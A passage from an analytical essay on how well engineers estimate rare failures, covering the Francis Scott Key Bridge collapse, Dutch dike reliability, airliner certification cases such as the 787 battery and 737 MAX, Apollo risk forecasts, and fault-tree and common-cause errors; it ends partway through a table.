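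Building collapses are harder to count because the United States has a national inventory of bridges but not of buildings. Estimates range from roughly 1 in 100,000 to well below 1 in a million per building per year, which is too wide to show whether buildings meet the European target, which works out at about 1 in 700,000 per year.

The causes of individual collapses are often clearer. In 1981, two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell and killed 114 people. A change to the rods that held them up had doubled the load on one set of connections, which was a bigger effect than any plausible variation in the strength of the steel. Investigators found that even the original design would not have met the building code.

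### Dams

Engineers often quote a historical failure rate for large dams of about 1 in 10,000 per dam-year. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many large dams in the American West, sees a growing case for making a dam safer when its risk is above roughly the same level. So the average dam in the historical record was about as risky as the bureau now accepts.

The average failure rate is a poor guide to any particular dam. Dams built since about 1950 have failed much less often than older ones, and many failures happen when a reservoir fills for the first time, as at Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976. Most failures of earth dams come from water flowing over the top or from internal erosion, where seeping water carries soil out of the dam. Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood too large for the spillway, although the worst floods are far rarer than any in their records. They have no generally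 accepted way to calculate the chance of internal erosion from first principles, and often start from the historical failure rate and adjust it for the dam in question. The calculated risk of such dams may therefore agree with the historical record partly because it was derived from that record.

### The Francis Scott Key Bridge

Early on 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali was leaving Baltimore when it lost power and hit one of the two main piers of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traced the first blackout to a single loose wire, which a badly placed label had kept from going all the way into its terminal. The crew restored power after 58 seconds, but the ship lost it again because its generators were getting fuel from a pump that did not restart by itself.

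A pilot's warning gave police time to stop traffic, and the last vehicles left the bridge 48 seconds before the impact. Nobody warned the road crew working on it, and six of them died. Replacing the bridge will cost an estimated $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion.

The designers had considered ships, although the standards they followed did not mention ship collisions. When the bridge opened in 1977, it had fenders around its main piers and four dolphins, free-standing structures in the water meant to stop or deflect a stray ship. The Dali missed all four dolphins. In 1980 a container ship with about a tenth of the Dali's displacement hit the pier that the Dali later struck, and the fender stopped it. Workers then rebuilt the fender to the original design. Inspectors in 2021 and 2023 rated the pier protection as "in place and functioning properly", but their job was to check its condition, and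 they did not assess whether it could stop a modern ship.

A method for assessing that had existed since 1991. After a ship brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida in 1980, the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published a formula for the yearly frequency of collapse:

frequency = *N* × *PA* × *PG* × *PC* × *PF*

*N* is the number of ships that pass each year, *PA* the probability that a ship goes off course, *PG* the probability that a stray ship hits the pier, and *PC* the probability that the hit causes a collapse. *PF* lowers the result if dolphins (protective structures in the water) or land shield the pier. The analyst adds the results for every pier and ship size. The total should be below 1 in 10,000 per year for a critical bridge and 1 in 1,000 for an ordinary one.

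*Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (NTSB, 2025) applied this formula to the Key Bridge using recent vessel traffic and calculated a collapse frequency of 0.0029 per year, or about 1 in 340. The two main piers accounted for 98 per cent of that frequency, which was almost 30 times the limit for a critical bridge.

Ocean-going ships passed under the bridge 3,775 times in 2023. At AASHTO's basic rate of 0.6 stray ships per 10,000 passages, roughly one ship would go off course near the bridge every four years. The NTSB's result then implies that about 1 in 80 of those ships would bring the bridge down.

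The investigators made this calculation after the collapse, but hindsight probably affected them less than it affected NASA's later assessments of the shuttle, because the formula was more than thirty years old. At 1 in 340 per year, the chance of a collapse within ten years is only about 3 per cent, so the figure does not mean that anyone could have predicted the accident. With the calculation, the owner would have known that the bridge was far more dangerous than the guidelines allowed, and that the piers beside the channel were the place to spend money.

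### A wrong estimate and no estimate

The 1 in 10,000 was a limit, and nobody had claimed that the Key Bridge met it, so the 30-fold gap doesn't measure anyone's overconfidence. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, had never calculated whether it did. AASHTO recommended the calculation for older bridges, and Maryland officials sat on committees that worked on the later guidance, but no federal body could require it for a bridge designed before 1991.

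NASA's managers wrongly estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, but outsiders could challenge that figure using the failure record of other rockets. Maryland had no estimate to challenge, and risks that nobody has estimated tend to get no safety funding.

Jimenez and colleagues say that the old standards left out ship collisions because a collapse from one seemed exceedingly rare. The designers' implicit judgement may have been reasonable in the 1970s, but ships then grew much larger, especially after the expansion of the Panama Canal in 2016, and there was no calculation on file to update.

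The authority still blames the ship. In a statement quoted by CBS News, it called the disaster "the sole fault of the Dali", accused the ship's owner and operator of gross negligence, and said that the bridge had complied with its federal permits. The NTSB agrees that the loose wire caused the collision, but found that the bridge's lack of protection contributed to the collapse. An assessment could have led the bridge's owner to improve that protection. Bridge owners can't prevent blackouts on ships, but they can expect some, which is why the formula includes a rate for them.

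Regulators also had an earlier chance to find bridges like this one. After the Sunshine Skyway collapse, the NTSB asked for a study of which existing bridges lacked adequate pier protection. *NTSB Urgent Recommendations*, a Federal Highway Administration presentation, lists the results as a regulation, a technical advisory and a new entry in the national bridge inventory. An inspector can fill in an entry on pier protection without anyone calculating whether the protection is adequate.

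### The other bridges

The Key Bridge was typical in having no assessment. The NTSB identified 72 older bridges that ocean-going ships often pass under, and owners had recently assessed only four of them. In March 2025 the NTSB asked the 30 owners of the other 68 to assess theirs.

Owners had finished the calculation for 36 of the 68 bridges by 25 November 2025, according to the NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses*. They reported 14 bridges over the limit and 22 under it. The NTSB did not check their calculations, and the other 32 bridges may turn out better or worse. Even so, if owners had skipped the calculation because they could tell their bridges were safe, we would not expect 14 of the first 36 to be over the limit. The 14 include both Chesapeake Bay bridges. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owns them and the Key Bridge, is now developing a plan to reduce the risk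 to the Chesapeake Bay bridges.

The calculated risk narrowly supported one owner's confidence in its bridge. The Mackinac Bridge Authority's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* quotes its director, Kim Nowack, as saying the result "confirms what we've long believed to be true", that the risk is extremely low. The calculated figure was 0.000097 per year, only 3 per cent below the limit, so a few more ships a year could have pushed the risk above it.

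Jimenez and colleagues used ship-tracking data to estimate how often large ships will hit American bridges, whether or not the bridges then collapse. They estimated that the Key Bridge would be hit about once in 33 years. They put the chance that at least one of the 54 bridges most at risk is hit at about 44 per cent per year. The most exposed is the Huey P. Long Bridge in Louisiana, with an estimated strike about once in 17 years. To keep its chance of collapse from these strikes within 1 in 10,000 per year, it would have to survive all but about 1 in 600 of them.

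Jimenez and colleagues call their overall estimate consistent with history, but they compare it with a record of 17 American bridges that collapsed after vessels hit them between 1960 and 2011, or one every three years. (They give one every 2.4 years because they count the period as 41 years instead of 51.) That record counts only collapses, whereas they estimate strikes, and it includes barges, which they leave out. Counting how often large ships have hit these 54 bridges would be a better test. The formula may well overestimate how often vessels go astray, since a study of Florida bridges that they cite found that barges did so only about half as often as AASHTO assumes.

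Even if all 105 of the busiest bridges in the study met the AASHTO limit exactly, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of collapse per year, one of them would still fall about once a century. The risk may also grow. *Coast Guard Key Bridge Inquiry Finds U.S. Ports Facing Growing Risks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a US Coast Guard review of port infrastructure, published in September 2026, found the risks rising as ships get larger.

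### Dutch dikes

Engineers in the Netherlands often have the opposite worry, that their official models overstate the chance that flood defences will fail. Dutch law sets a maximum failure probability for each stretch of dike, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 30,000 per year, and the government prescribes the models for checking it. Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2022), in *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, say that the models' results are plausible for a short section of dike but, added up over the whole country, imply a breach every few years, which does not match experience. If the government acted on these results, it would have to strengthen dikes throughout the country, which it probably could not afford.

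Rongen and colleagues studied the 525 dike sections along the Dutch branches of the Rhine. An earlier national study had calculated a failure probability for each section. When these are combined, the chance of at least one failure per year is 1 in 100 if the sections all tend to fail in the same floods, and 1 in 15 if they fail independently. Although assuming independence lowers the estimated risk for a reactor's backup generators, it raises the estimate for a system of dikes because one failure is enough to cause a flood.

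A long record without a breach is evidence against a failure probability of 1 in 15 per year, but it is little evidence for or against 1 in 100. The chance of getting through 50 years without a failure is about 3 per cent at 1 in 15 and 61 per cent at 1 in 100.

Twelve experts completed the study, which used Cooke's method of weighting experts by their answers to test questions. They gave the river flows at which they thought there was a 1, 5, 25, 50 and 95 per cent chance that at least one dike would fail. Rongen and colleagues combined these answers with statistics on how often the river reaches each flow, and got a risk of roughly 1 in 100 per year. Most of the experts' individual answers implied a lower risk, and a few a far lower one, although the most pessimistic expert's implied about 1 in 30.

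The experts also answered detailed questions about how individual dikes fail, and Rongen and colleagues used these answers to correct the models section by section. This gave much higher risks for most of the experts, in some cases more than one failure a year, because their ranges were wide. Suppose an expert is unsure how strong a dike is and allows a 1 per cent chance that it will fail at a water level the river reaches every year. If 525 sections each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, at least one will fail in 99 years out of 100.

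The two experts who did best on the test questions also ran into this problem. For one typical dike, they put the risk of piping, in which water carries sand out from underneath, at 10 to 100 times the model's figure. Half the experts gave a higher risk than the model for that dike, even though they shared the impression that the model was too pessimistic. Experts with better calibration scores did not give more consistent answers to the two sets of questions. Wide ranges help an expert score well on ordinary quantities, but they can produce absurd results when an analyst uses them to calculate the probability of a rare event.

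The experts probably did better on the whole river because they had something to compare it with. They knew that the 1995 flood had peaked at about 12,000 cubic metres per second, and that engineers had designed the latest river works for 16,000. They had no such reference points for a single section, and nobody told them during the exercise what their answers added up to. This suggests that experts should see that total before anyone relies on their detailed answers. The estimate of 1 in 100 could still be wrong, since it is no easier to test against actual breaches than the models are.

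### Hidden strength

Part of the gap between the Dutch models and experience may come from the models' definition of failure. In the official calculations, a dike fails if its slope slides or water starts to carry sand from under it, even if it doesn't breach, but people remember only the floods. Crews can also save a weakened dike with sandbags, a possibility Rongen and colleagues told their experts to ignore.

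Bridges and buildings have reserves of strength too. Steel and concrete are usually stronger than the minimum in the specification, and when one beam weakens, its neighbours can often take some of the load. An engineer who doesn't know the strength of the soil will normally assume a low value. This is sensible in design, but using the same cautious values in a probability calculation makes the known ways of failing look more likely than they are. Hazards missing from the calculation add nothing to the total, so the same calculation can exaggerate the risk that a bridge will buckle under traffic and ignore the risk that a ship will knock it down.

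Engineers can learn about some of this hidden strength from a structure's history. Suppose they load the invented beam with 150 tonnes and it holds without damage. They can then rule out every strength below 150 tonnes, and the beam's chance of failure drops from 7 in 100,000 to about 4 in a million. Most of the original risk came from the possibility that the beam was unusually weak, and the test has shown that it isn't. A dike that held in 1995 has passed a similar test, although it may have deteriorated since, and a future flood could be higher or last longer. The Key Bridge survived a collision in 1980, but that ship was so much lighter than the Dali that the bridge's survival was almost no evidence about whether it would withstand the Dali.

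## When have engineers been right, or too pessimistic?

The shuttle, Fukushima and the Key Bridge are famous because they failed. People seldom build things they expect to fail, so engineers will usually have given a low estimate of the risk before a famous disaster, however good they are at estimating.

Suppose engineers estimate that each of 10,000 machines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. About 10 will fail if the estimates are right, and about 100 if the true risk is ten times higher. A historian who wrote about ten of the failures would produce much the same book in either case, because engineers had called each one a 1 in 1,000 risk. To find out whether the estimates were right, the historian would also have to count the machines that worked.

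### Choosing cases by the date of the estimate

The remedy is to choose cases by when the estimate was made, regardless of how they turned out. A researcher might follow up every estimate of a certain kind from 1975, including those for machines that ran for forty years without making the news.

Some of the evidence in earlier sections meets this standard. The organisers at Muar and Ballina collected the predictions before the ground gave way, and Friedman scored every answer from the officials. The Reactor Safety Study covered the whole American fleet and came out before the Three Mile Island accident. The counts of early launcher failures cover whole families of rockets but don't include engineers' estimates for them. The shuttle, the Key Bridge and the Hyatt Regency walkways don't meet the standard, because people went back to examine them after the deaths.

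The errors are smaller in the fairer tests. The median Ballina entrant overestimated the strength of the foundation by about 60 per cent, and the American reactor record is compatible with no error, whereas the shuttle's managers were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. So the famous cases probably exaggerate how bad engineers' estimates usually are. But none of the fairer tests involved a claim as extreme as the shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000 per flight.

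Selection can't explain away every bad estimate, either. If the shuttle managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. Even if we had picked the worst of a thousand programmes with equally good estimates, the chance of finding a record that bad would be about 1 in 1,000, and there have been far fewer than a thousand crewed spacecraft programmes. Selection matters much more for the worldwide reactor record, which had about a 4 per cent chance of being this bad if the 1975 estimate was right.

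### One in a billion

Civil aviation offers the best chance to count the cases where engineers were right, because manufacturers build thousands of nearly identical aircraft, investigators record the crashes, and regulators require a safety assessment before a new type can carry passengers.

The target of 1 in a billion per flight hour applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance to manufacturers, traces this number to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the chance of a severe accident at about 1 in a million per flight hour and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of such accidents. They therefore wanted the combined chance of catastrophic system failures to stay below 1 in 10 million per flight hour. Adding up every hazard was impractical,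 so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 such failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 1 in a billion.

Airliners have done better than the regulators asked. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives the average length of a jet flight in 2025 as about 2.4 hours. That makes roughly one fatal accident per 13 million hours from all causes, including pilot error and bad weather, which is rarer than the one per 10 million hours that the British allowed for system failures alone. If system failures still cause a tenth of fatal accidents, they cause about one per 130 million hours. These figures are rough, partly because IATA includes propeller aircraft, which tend to make shorter flights.

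The record supports the total but is too short to confirm the figure for any single failure condition. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without that failure. Boeing counts 1.97 billion flight hours for all Western-built commercial jets since 1959.

The FAA says that the probability figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure seems.

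### Downer's explanation

Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that tests and models could never have made these assessments so accurate. To test whether an engine can survive bird strikes, for example, engineers fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, but they still dispute which birds to use, how many and at what speed. An aircraft can fly with one engine out, but birds travel in flocks, so the engines don't fail independently.

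Downer argues that regulators in practice rely on the record of earlier aircraft. They look at how often the previous model failed, judge that the changes won't make failures more frequent, and assume that the new model will be about as reliable. This works because manufacturers change so little at a time. Military aircraft, for example, had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before airliners adopted them.

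Manufacturers also learn from crashes. The Comet, an early British jet airliner, had rectangular windows that caused cracks at the corners. Pressure tests had not revealed the problem, and engineers discovered it only after two crashes in 1953 and 1954.

The industry's history fits this account. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing Boeing's data, puts the fatal accident rate at more than 35 per million flights in 1959 and less than five by 1969. It is now about 0.2. Design explains only part of the fall, because pilot training, navigation and air traffic control also improved. Still, when jets were new, engineers probably couldn't have achieved today's safety by calculation alone.

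Boeing's figures for its 737, which has been in service since the 1960s, show the same pattern until the latest version.

| Version of the 737 | Crashes that killed people and destroyed the aircraft | Rate per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| -100 and -200 | 51 | 0.87 |
| -300 to -500 | 21 | 0.27 |
| -600 to -900 | 11 | 0.08 |
| MAX | 2 | 0.27 |

Two crashes are too few to establish that the MAX is more dangerous overall than the version before it. The MAX had made roughly 7.4 million flights by the end of 2025, and at the older version's crash rate there would be about a 12 per cent chance of two or more crashes in that many flights.

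Downer's main example of a break with tradition is Concorde, which had a new wing, new alloys and twice the speed of other airliners. It crashed once in about 50,000 flights, which is a far higher rate than ordinary jets have, but is again based on only one crash. The DC-10, a conventional jet of the same period, had 1.28 fatal losses per million flights in Boeing's table. At that rate, Concorde would have had about a 6 per cent chance of at least one fatal loss in its 50,000 flights. Concorde's record is some evidence for Downer's theory, but the failures of newer aircraft test it in more detail.

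### The 787 battery

The Boeing 787 was the first large airliner designed with permanently installed lithium-ion batteries. Boeing estimated that a battery cell would overheat and vent about once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice in nine days, once on a parked aircraft in Boston and once in flight over Japan. The fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours by then. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) describes how Boeing reached its estimate.

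The two events in 52,000 hours amount to a rate almost 400 times the estimate. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in under 250,000 hours, a rate about 120 times the estimate. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more events in 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 74,000.

The battery gets attention because it failed, so the calculation has to allow for the many other estimates that could have failed instead. If fifty new types of airliner had each come with 100 estimates like this one, and all 5,000 were right, the chance that at least one would look as bad as the battery's did after 52,000 hours would be about 6.5 per cent. A similar calculation that includes the third event gives about 1 per cent. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation even after allowing for selection.

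Boeing based its figure on about 14,000 industrial cells from the same manufacturer, none of which had failed. That may have been enough data. Each 787 carries two batteries of eight cells, so a rate of 1 in 10 million flight hours means one failure per 160 million cell-hours. Supporting that rate by the rule of three takes 480 million cell-hours without a failure, which 14,000 cells would accumulate in about four years.

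The industrial cells were a poor guide to the cells on the aircraft. The NTSB found no analysis of whether the two kinds of cell faced similar use and conditions. The manufacturer had also driven a nail through one cell of a development battery to see whether a short circuit would spread. It did not spread, but that battery differed from the final design and the test did not reproduce the worst conditions in service. In Boston, the overheating spread from one cell to the other seven.

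Nobody died in either event. Regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing had enclosed the batteries in steel and added a duct to carry smoke outside. As Downer would expect, the calculation failed on a part with little relevant service history, and the mistake became clear once the planes were in service.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is harder to reconcile with Downer's account, because it was a modest revision of one of the most familiar aircraft in the world. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to an existing control system, which moved the tail to push the nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS during a flight, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

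Boeing's crucial mistake was to assume that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the tail. It therefore classed the failure as "major" instead of "catastrophic". In the FAA's scheme, a major failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. The classification also allowed Boeing to build a system in which one faulty sensor could cause the failure, which the rules forbid for catastrophic failures.

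Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that the tests reproduced only the movement of the tail. They left out the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that a faulty sensor also set off. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing did not tell the FAA that in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in the simulator and had called the result "catastrophic".

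Three crews are known to have faced the fault in flight. The first noticed that the tail was moving by itself, switched off the electric controls and landed safely. The next day, another crew in the same aircraft countered the software more than 20 times before losing control. Five months later, the Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently switched off the electric controls too, but the aircraft remained hard to hold level. The controls seem to have been back on shortly before the crash.

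AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that, between the two crashes, the FAA expected 99 out of 100 crews to follow its new instructions and react within 10 seconds. The Ethiopian crew was the first known to face the fault after that. On the FAA's assumption, their chance of crashing once the sensor had failed was about 1 per cent.

Yet the same analysis projected 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the problem, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). Fewer than 400 aircraft were flying at the time, so this implied only about a 1 per cent chance of a crash in the next three months, and the FAA let them fly while Boeing worked on a fix. In its current guidance, the FAA says it does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible.

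Gradual change protects an aircraft only if engineers can tell which changes are small. MCAS looked like a minor extension of an existing system, but it depended on pilots in a situation that the 737's earlier service had never tested.

### Apollo's odds

Engineers can also be far too pessimistic. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that a NASA risk assessment put Apollo's chance of success at "less than 5 percent". Another prediction was that 30 astronauts would die for every three who returned.

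NASA attempted seven Moon landings and succeeded in six. The crew of the other mission, Apollo 13, survived an explosion and returned. If each mission had had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of six or more successes in seven would have been about 1 in 10 million. The 5 per cent estimate was therefore at least as wrong as the shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000, in the opposite direction. NASA's inspector general has since put the risk to Apollo crews at 1 in 10, which fits the record much better. At that risk, there was a 39 per cent chance that all nine crews who flew to the Moon would return, as they did. Three other astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967.

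Jones credits Apollo's success largely to the fear of failure, which made people design and fly more carefully. If so, the forecast helped prevent the failures it predicted. But it seems unlikely that extra care alone raised the chance of success from 5 per cent to 80 or 90, and small errors in the inputs could easily explain the rest of the difference. A spacecraft with 1,000 essential parts would succeed only 5 per cent of the time if each part worked 99.7 per cent of the time, but 82 per cent of the time if each worked 99.98 per cent of the time. An analyst who was slightly too cautious about every part would therefore predict that the mission was very likely to fail.

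NASA's administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the assessments. Jones calls this the fundamental cause of the Challenger disaster, since the shuttle's designers then accepted dangers that nobody had measured. Jones probably overstates how much calculation would have helped, because managers could replace a number with one they preferred. Jones also describes a later study that found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters, after which NASA assumed 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

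Other estimates have been too pessimistic by smaller factors. Estimates based on older solid-fuel rockets overstated the danger from the shuttle's boosters, and the official models of Dutch flood defences imply more breaches than the country has had. Here, as with Apollo, the analysts took failure rates from cruder equipment or combined many cautious assumptions.

### Setting fire to the air

In 1942, while planning the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy for a single bomb to burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, soon concluded that this would not happen, and the project went ahead.

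Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Such a fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy by radiation. The physicists had no good measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses, so they deliberately assumed that it fuses very easily. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The narrowest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at a temperature far higher than the bombs of the time could produce over a large enough volume. A further source of energy loss would have widened that margin.

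The physicists' safety factor of 1.6 is more credible than the factor of three that NASA's managers claimed for Challenger's O-rings, because the physicists chose assumptions that made ignition as easy as possible, while the managers started from damage they could not explain. The physicists still recommended more work, because their argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

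The dismissal was correct, though our survival is weak evidence of that. If the physicists had been wrong, nobody would be here to count the mistake, so any list of past dismissals of human extinction can contain only correct ones. This reverses the selection problem described at the start of this section. Better evidence came in 1979, when Weaver and Wood worked out the general conditions for such a chain reaction and found that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could meet them.

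In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed the project leader Arthur Compton, wrote that he would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. She added that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this popular story and said that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. The 1946 report compares energy gains with losses and gives no such probability, so the figure should not count as a physicists' forecast.

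### What the successes share

Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, while the physicists who asked whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere could not run even one test. But both the aircraft engineers and the physicists had a reason for confidence that did not depend on guessing a tiny probability correctly. The engineers had long records of very similar aircraft, and the physicists could use a simple energy balance and assume the worst wherever they were unsure.

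The same requirements explain the failures. Boeing's record for its battery cells came from different equipment, and its decades of experience with the 737 did not include pilots facing MCAS. Apollo's analysts made cautious assumptions, which can support a claim that a machine is safe enough, but treated the result as the actual chance of success. If the physicists' cautious assumptions had shown the air catching fire, they would have needed better measurements to find out whether it really would.

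A long service record makes the next aircraft safer only if people fix the problems it reveals. Regulators grounded the 787 after two battery failures and no deaths, but they did not ground the 737 MAX until its second crash, although the FAA's own analysis had projected many more crashes.

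## Why do estimates of rare failures go wrong?

Most of the bad estimates described so far went wrong before the arithmetic, when people decided which dangers to include and what to assume about them. General Electric's engineers multiplied correctly when they concluded that three reactor systems would fail together once in a million years, and Boeing's 14,000 industrial battery cells may really have run without a failure.

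### Dangers missing from the list

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published an experiment on whether people notice that a fault tree is incomplete. They showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. For every 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, the students estimated how many each branch would account for. Two other groups saw trees with three branches removed. The researchers told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

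People who saw a fault tree with some branches removed should have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues report how much of that share people moved, and how professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did on the same task.

| Who answered | Branches removed | "All other" on the full tree | What it should have become | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
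| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students moved only 16 per cent of the missing share to "all other problems" and gave the rest to the causes they could see. The battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 per cent, though there were only 29 of them and they still overlooked most of what was missing. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start.

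These errors are too small to explain the worst estimates in engineering. An engineer who knew exactly how often the visible branches failed, and used these answers to allow for the rest, would underestimate the total by a factor of 1.4 to 2. But a car's main faults are all fairly common, whereas aircraft and reactor engineers have spent decades reducing the dangers they know about, so most of the remaining risk may come from dangers that nobody has listed. If the known dangers add up to 1 in a million and someone has overlooked a danger of 1 in 10,000, the estimate is about 100 times too low.

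Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the students' mistake. People may judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, so they give little weight to a missing branch (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a branch they can see (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree seemed by changing the story that came with it, and separately watched people think up causes and sort them into categories. Availability was a broad source of error and ambiguity added to it, but credibility explained none of it.

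Availability affects the expert who drew the diagram as well as the students. If credibility had been the explanation, only the students would have been affected, and their trust in an expert's diagram would have been fairly sensible. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford reactors proposed calculating the chance of a disaster by studying each event in the chain that could lead to it. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), the company realised within eight months that it couldn't get realistic figures, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure. Also, neither the statisticians nor the engineers knew both the reactors and the statistics.

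Slovic and colleagues list the kinds of failure that experts tend to overlook, including those caused by human error and by the way a system behaves as a whole. The designers of the DC-10 airliner, for example, had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. A congressional committee blamed the collapse of Teton Dam on engineers who were certain they had solved the serious problems that arose during construction. At the time, engineers usually didn't calculate a failure probability for a new dam, although about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled.

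Some omissions come from assumptions that analysts make for convenience. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that nuclear risk assessments assume plants have no design problems, although plants report hundreds of them every year.

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that whatever an analyst leaves out of a model does not widen its error bars, because it does not appear in the model. If an analyst varies every input to a fault tree 10,000 times, the resulting range reflects uncertainty about those inputs, but it is no wider when the tree is missing a branch.

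### Safeguards that fail together

General Electric's estimate of 1966 multiplied three yearly failure rates:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

Suppose instead that 5 per cent of each system's failures have a common cause, such as a fire, that disables all three. Common-cause failures then happen at a rate of

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per year

or once in 2,000 years. The other 95 per cent of failures are still independent, and they add

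0.0095 × 0.0095 × 0.0095 ≈ 0.0000009 per year

which makes almost no difference. The total is still about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the company's figure. A fourth system of the same kind would cut the independent part to less than 1 in 100 million, but if the same causes disabled it too, the total would stay at 1 in 2,000.

The 5 per cent figure is an illustration, but a much smaller share would also ruin the estimate. At 1 per cent, the three systems would fail together once in 10,000 years. Common causes would have to account for at most 1 failure in 10,000 to add no more to the risk than independent failures do. A system that fails once a century would take a million years to fail 10,000 times, so nobody could confirm a share that low from operating records.

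Rubel (1976) proposed a risk model that expresses this dependence as a conditional probability, which is easier to judge. If General Electric's three systems were independent, the chance that the other two had also failed once one had would be 1 in 10,000. If 5 per cent of failures come from common causes, the chance is about 1 in 20. An engineer who imagines what could have disabled the first system may find 1 in 10,000 hard to believe.

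The two approaches gave very different results in a dispute over emergency shutdown systems, which stop a reactor's chain reaction by inserting control rods. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the US government's reactor safety committee, estimated that these systems would fail about once in a thousand attempts. Epler's estimate allowed for single causes that could disable several components at once, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. According to the American Nuclear Society, General Electric put the chance of an accident in which the shutdown system failed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

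Nobody could get a figure like 1 in 400 trillion from experience. It almost certainly comes from multiplying probabilities. If five safeguards each failed once in 1,000 attempts, and their failures were independent, all five would fail together once in a thousand trillion attempts. But a single event can damage several safeguards at once. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the cables that controlled them ran too close together. The tsunami at Fukushima similarly damaged multiple backup generators.

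### Incidents that grow

An analyst who knows how often incidents begin can still misjudge how often they become disasters. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) compared the losses implied by nuclear risk assessments, mainly the Reactor Safety Study, with a list of 99 nuclear incidents between 1952 and 2009 that had each killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. Losses above $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as the assessments predicted.

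To explore the gap, they used a simple model in which an incident passes through a series of levels. At each level it either stops or, with probability *q*, escalates to the next, where it does *m* times as much further damage as at the level before. The chance of at least *n* escalations is *qⁿ*. When *m* is greater than 1, the chance of a loss larger than some large amount *S* is roughly proportional to

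*S*^(−*k*), where *k* = |ln *q*| / ln *m*

A smaller *k* means very large losses are less rare compared with small ones. Sornette and colleagues chose *q* and *m* to fit first the predicted losses and then the recorded ones. The last three rows below follow from these values of *q* and *m*.

| | Fitted to predictions | Fitted to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of escalating at each level (*q*) | 90% | 95% |
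| Growth in damage at each level | 5% | 10% |
| Exponent *k* | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Escalations needed for a loss about 1,300 times the initial damage | 85 | 50 |
| Chance of that many escalations | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 13 |

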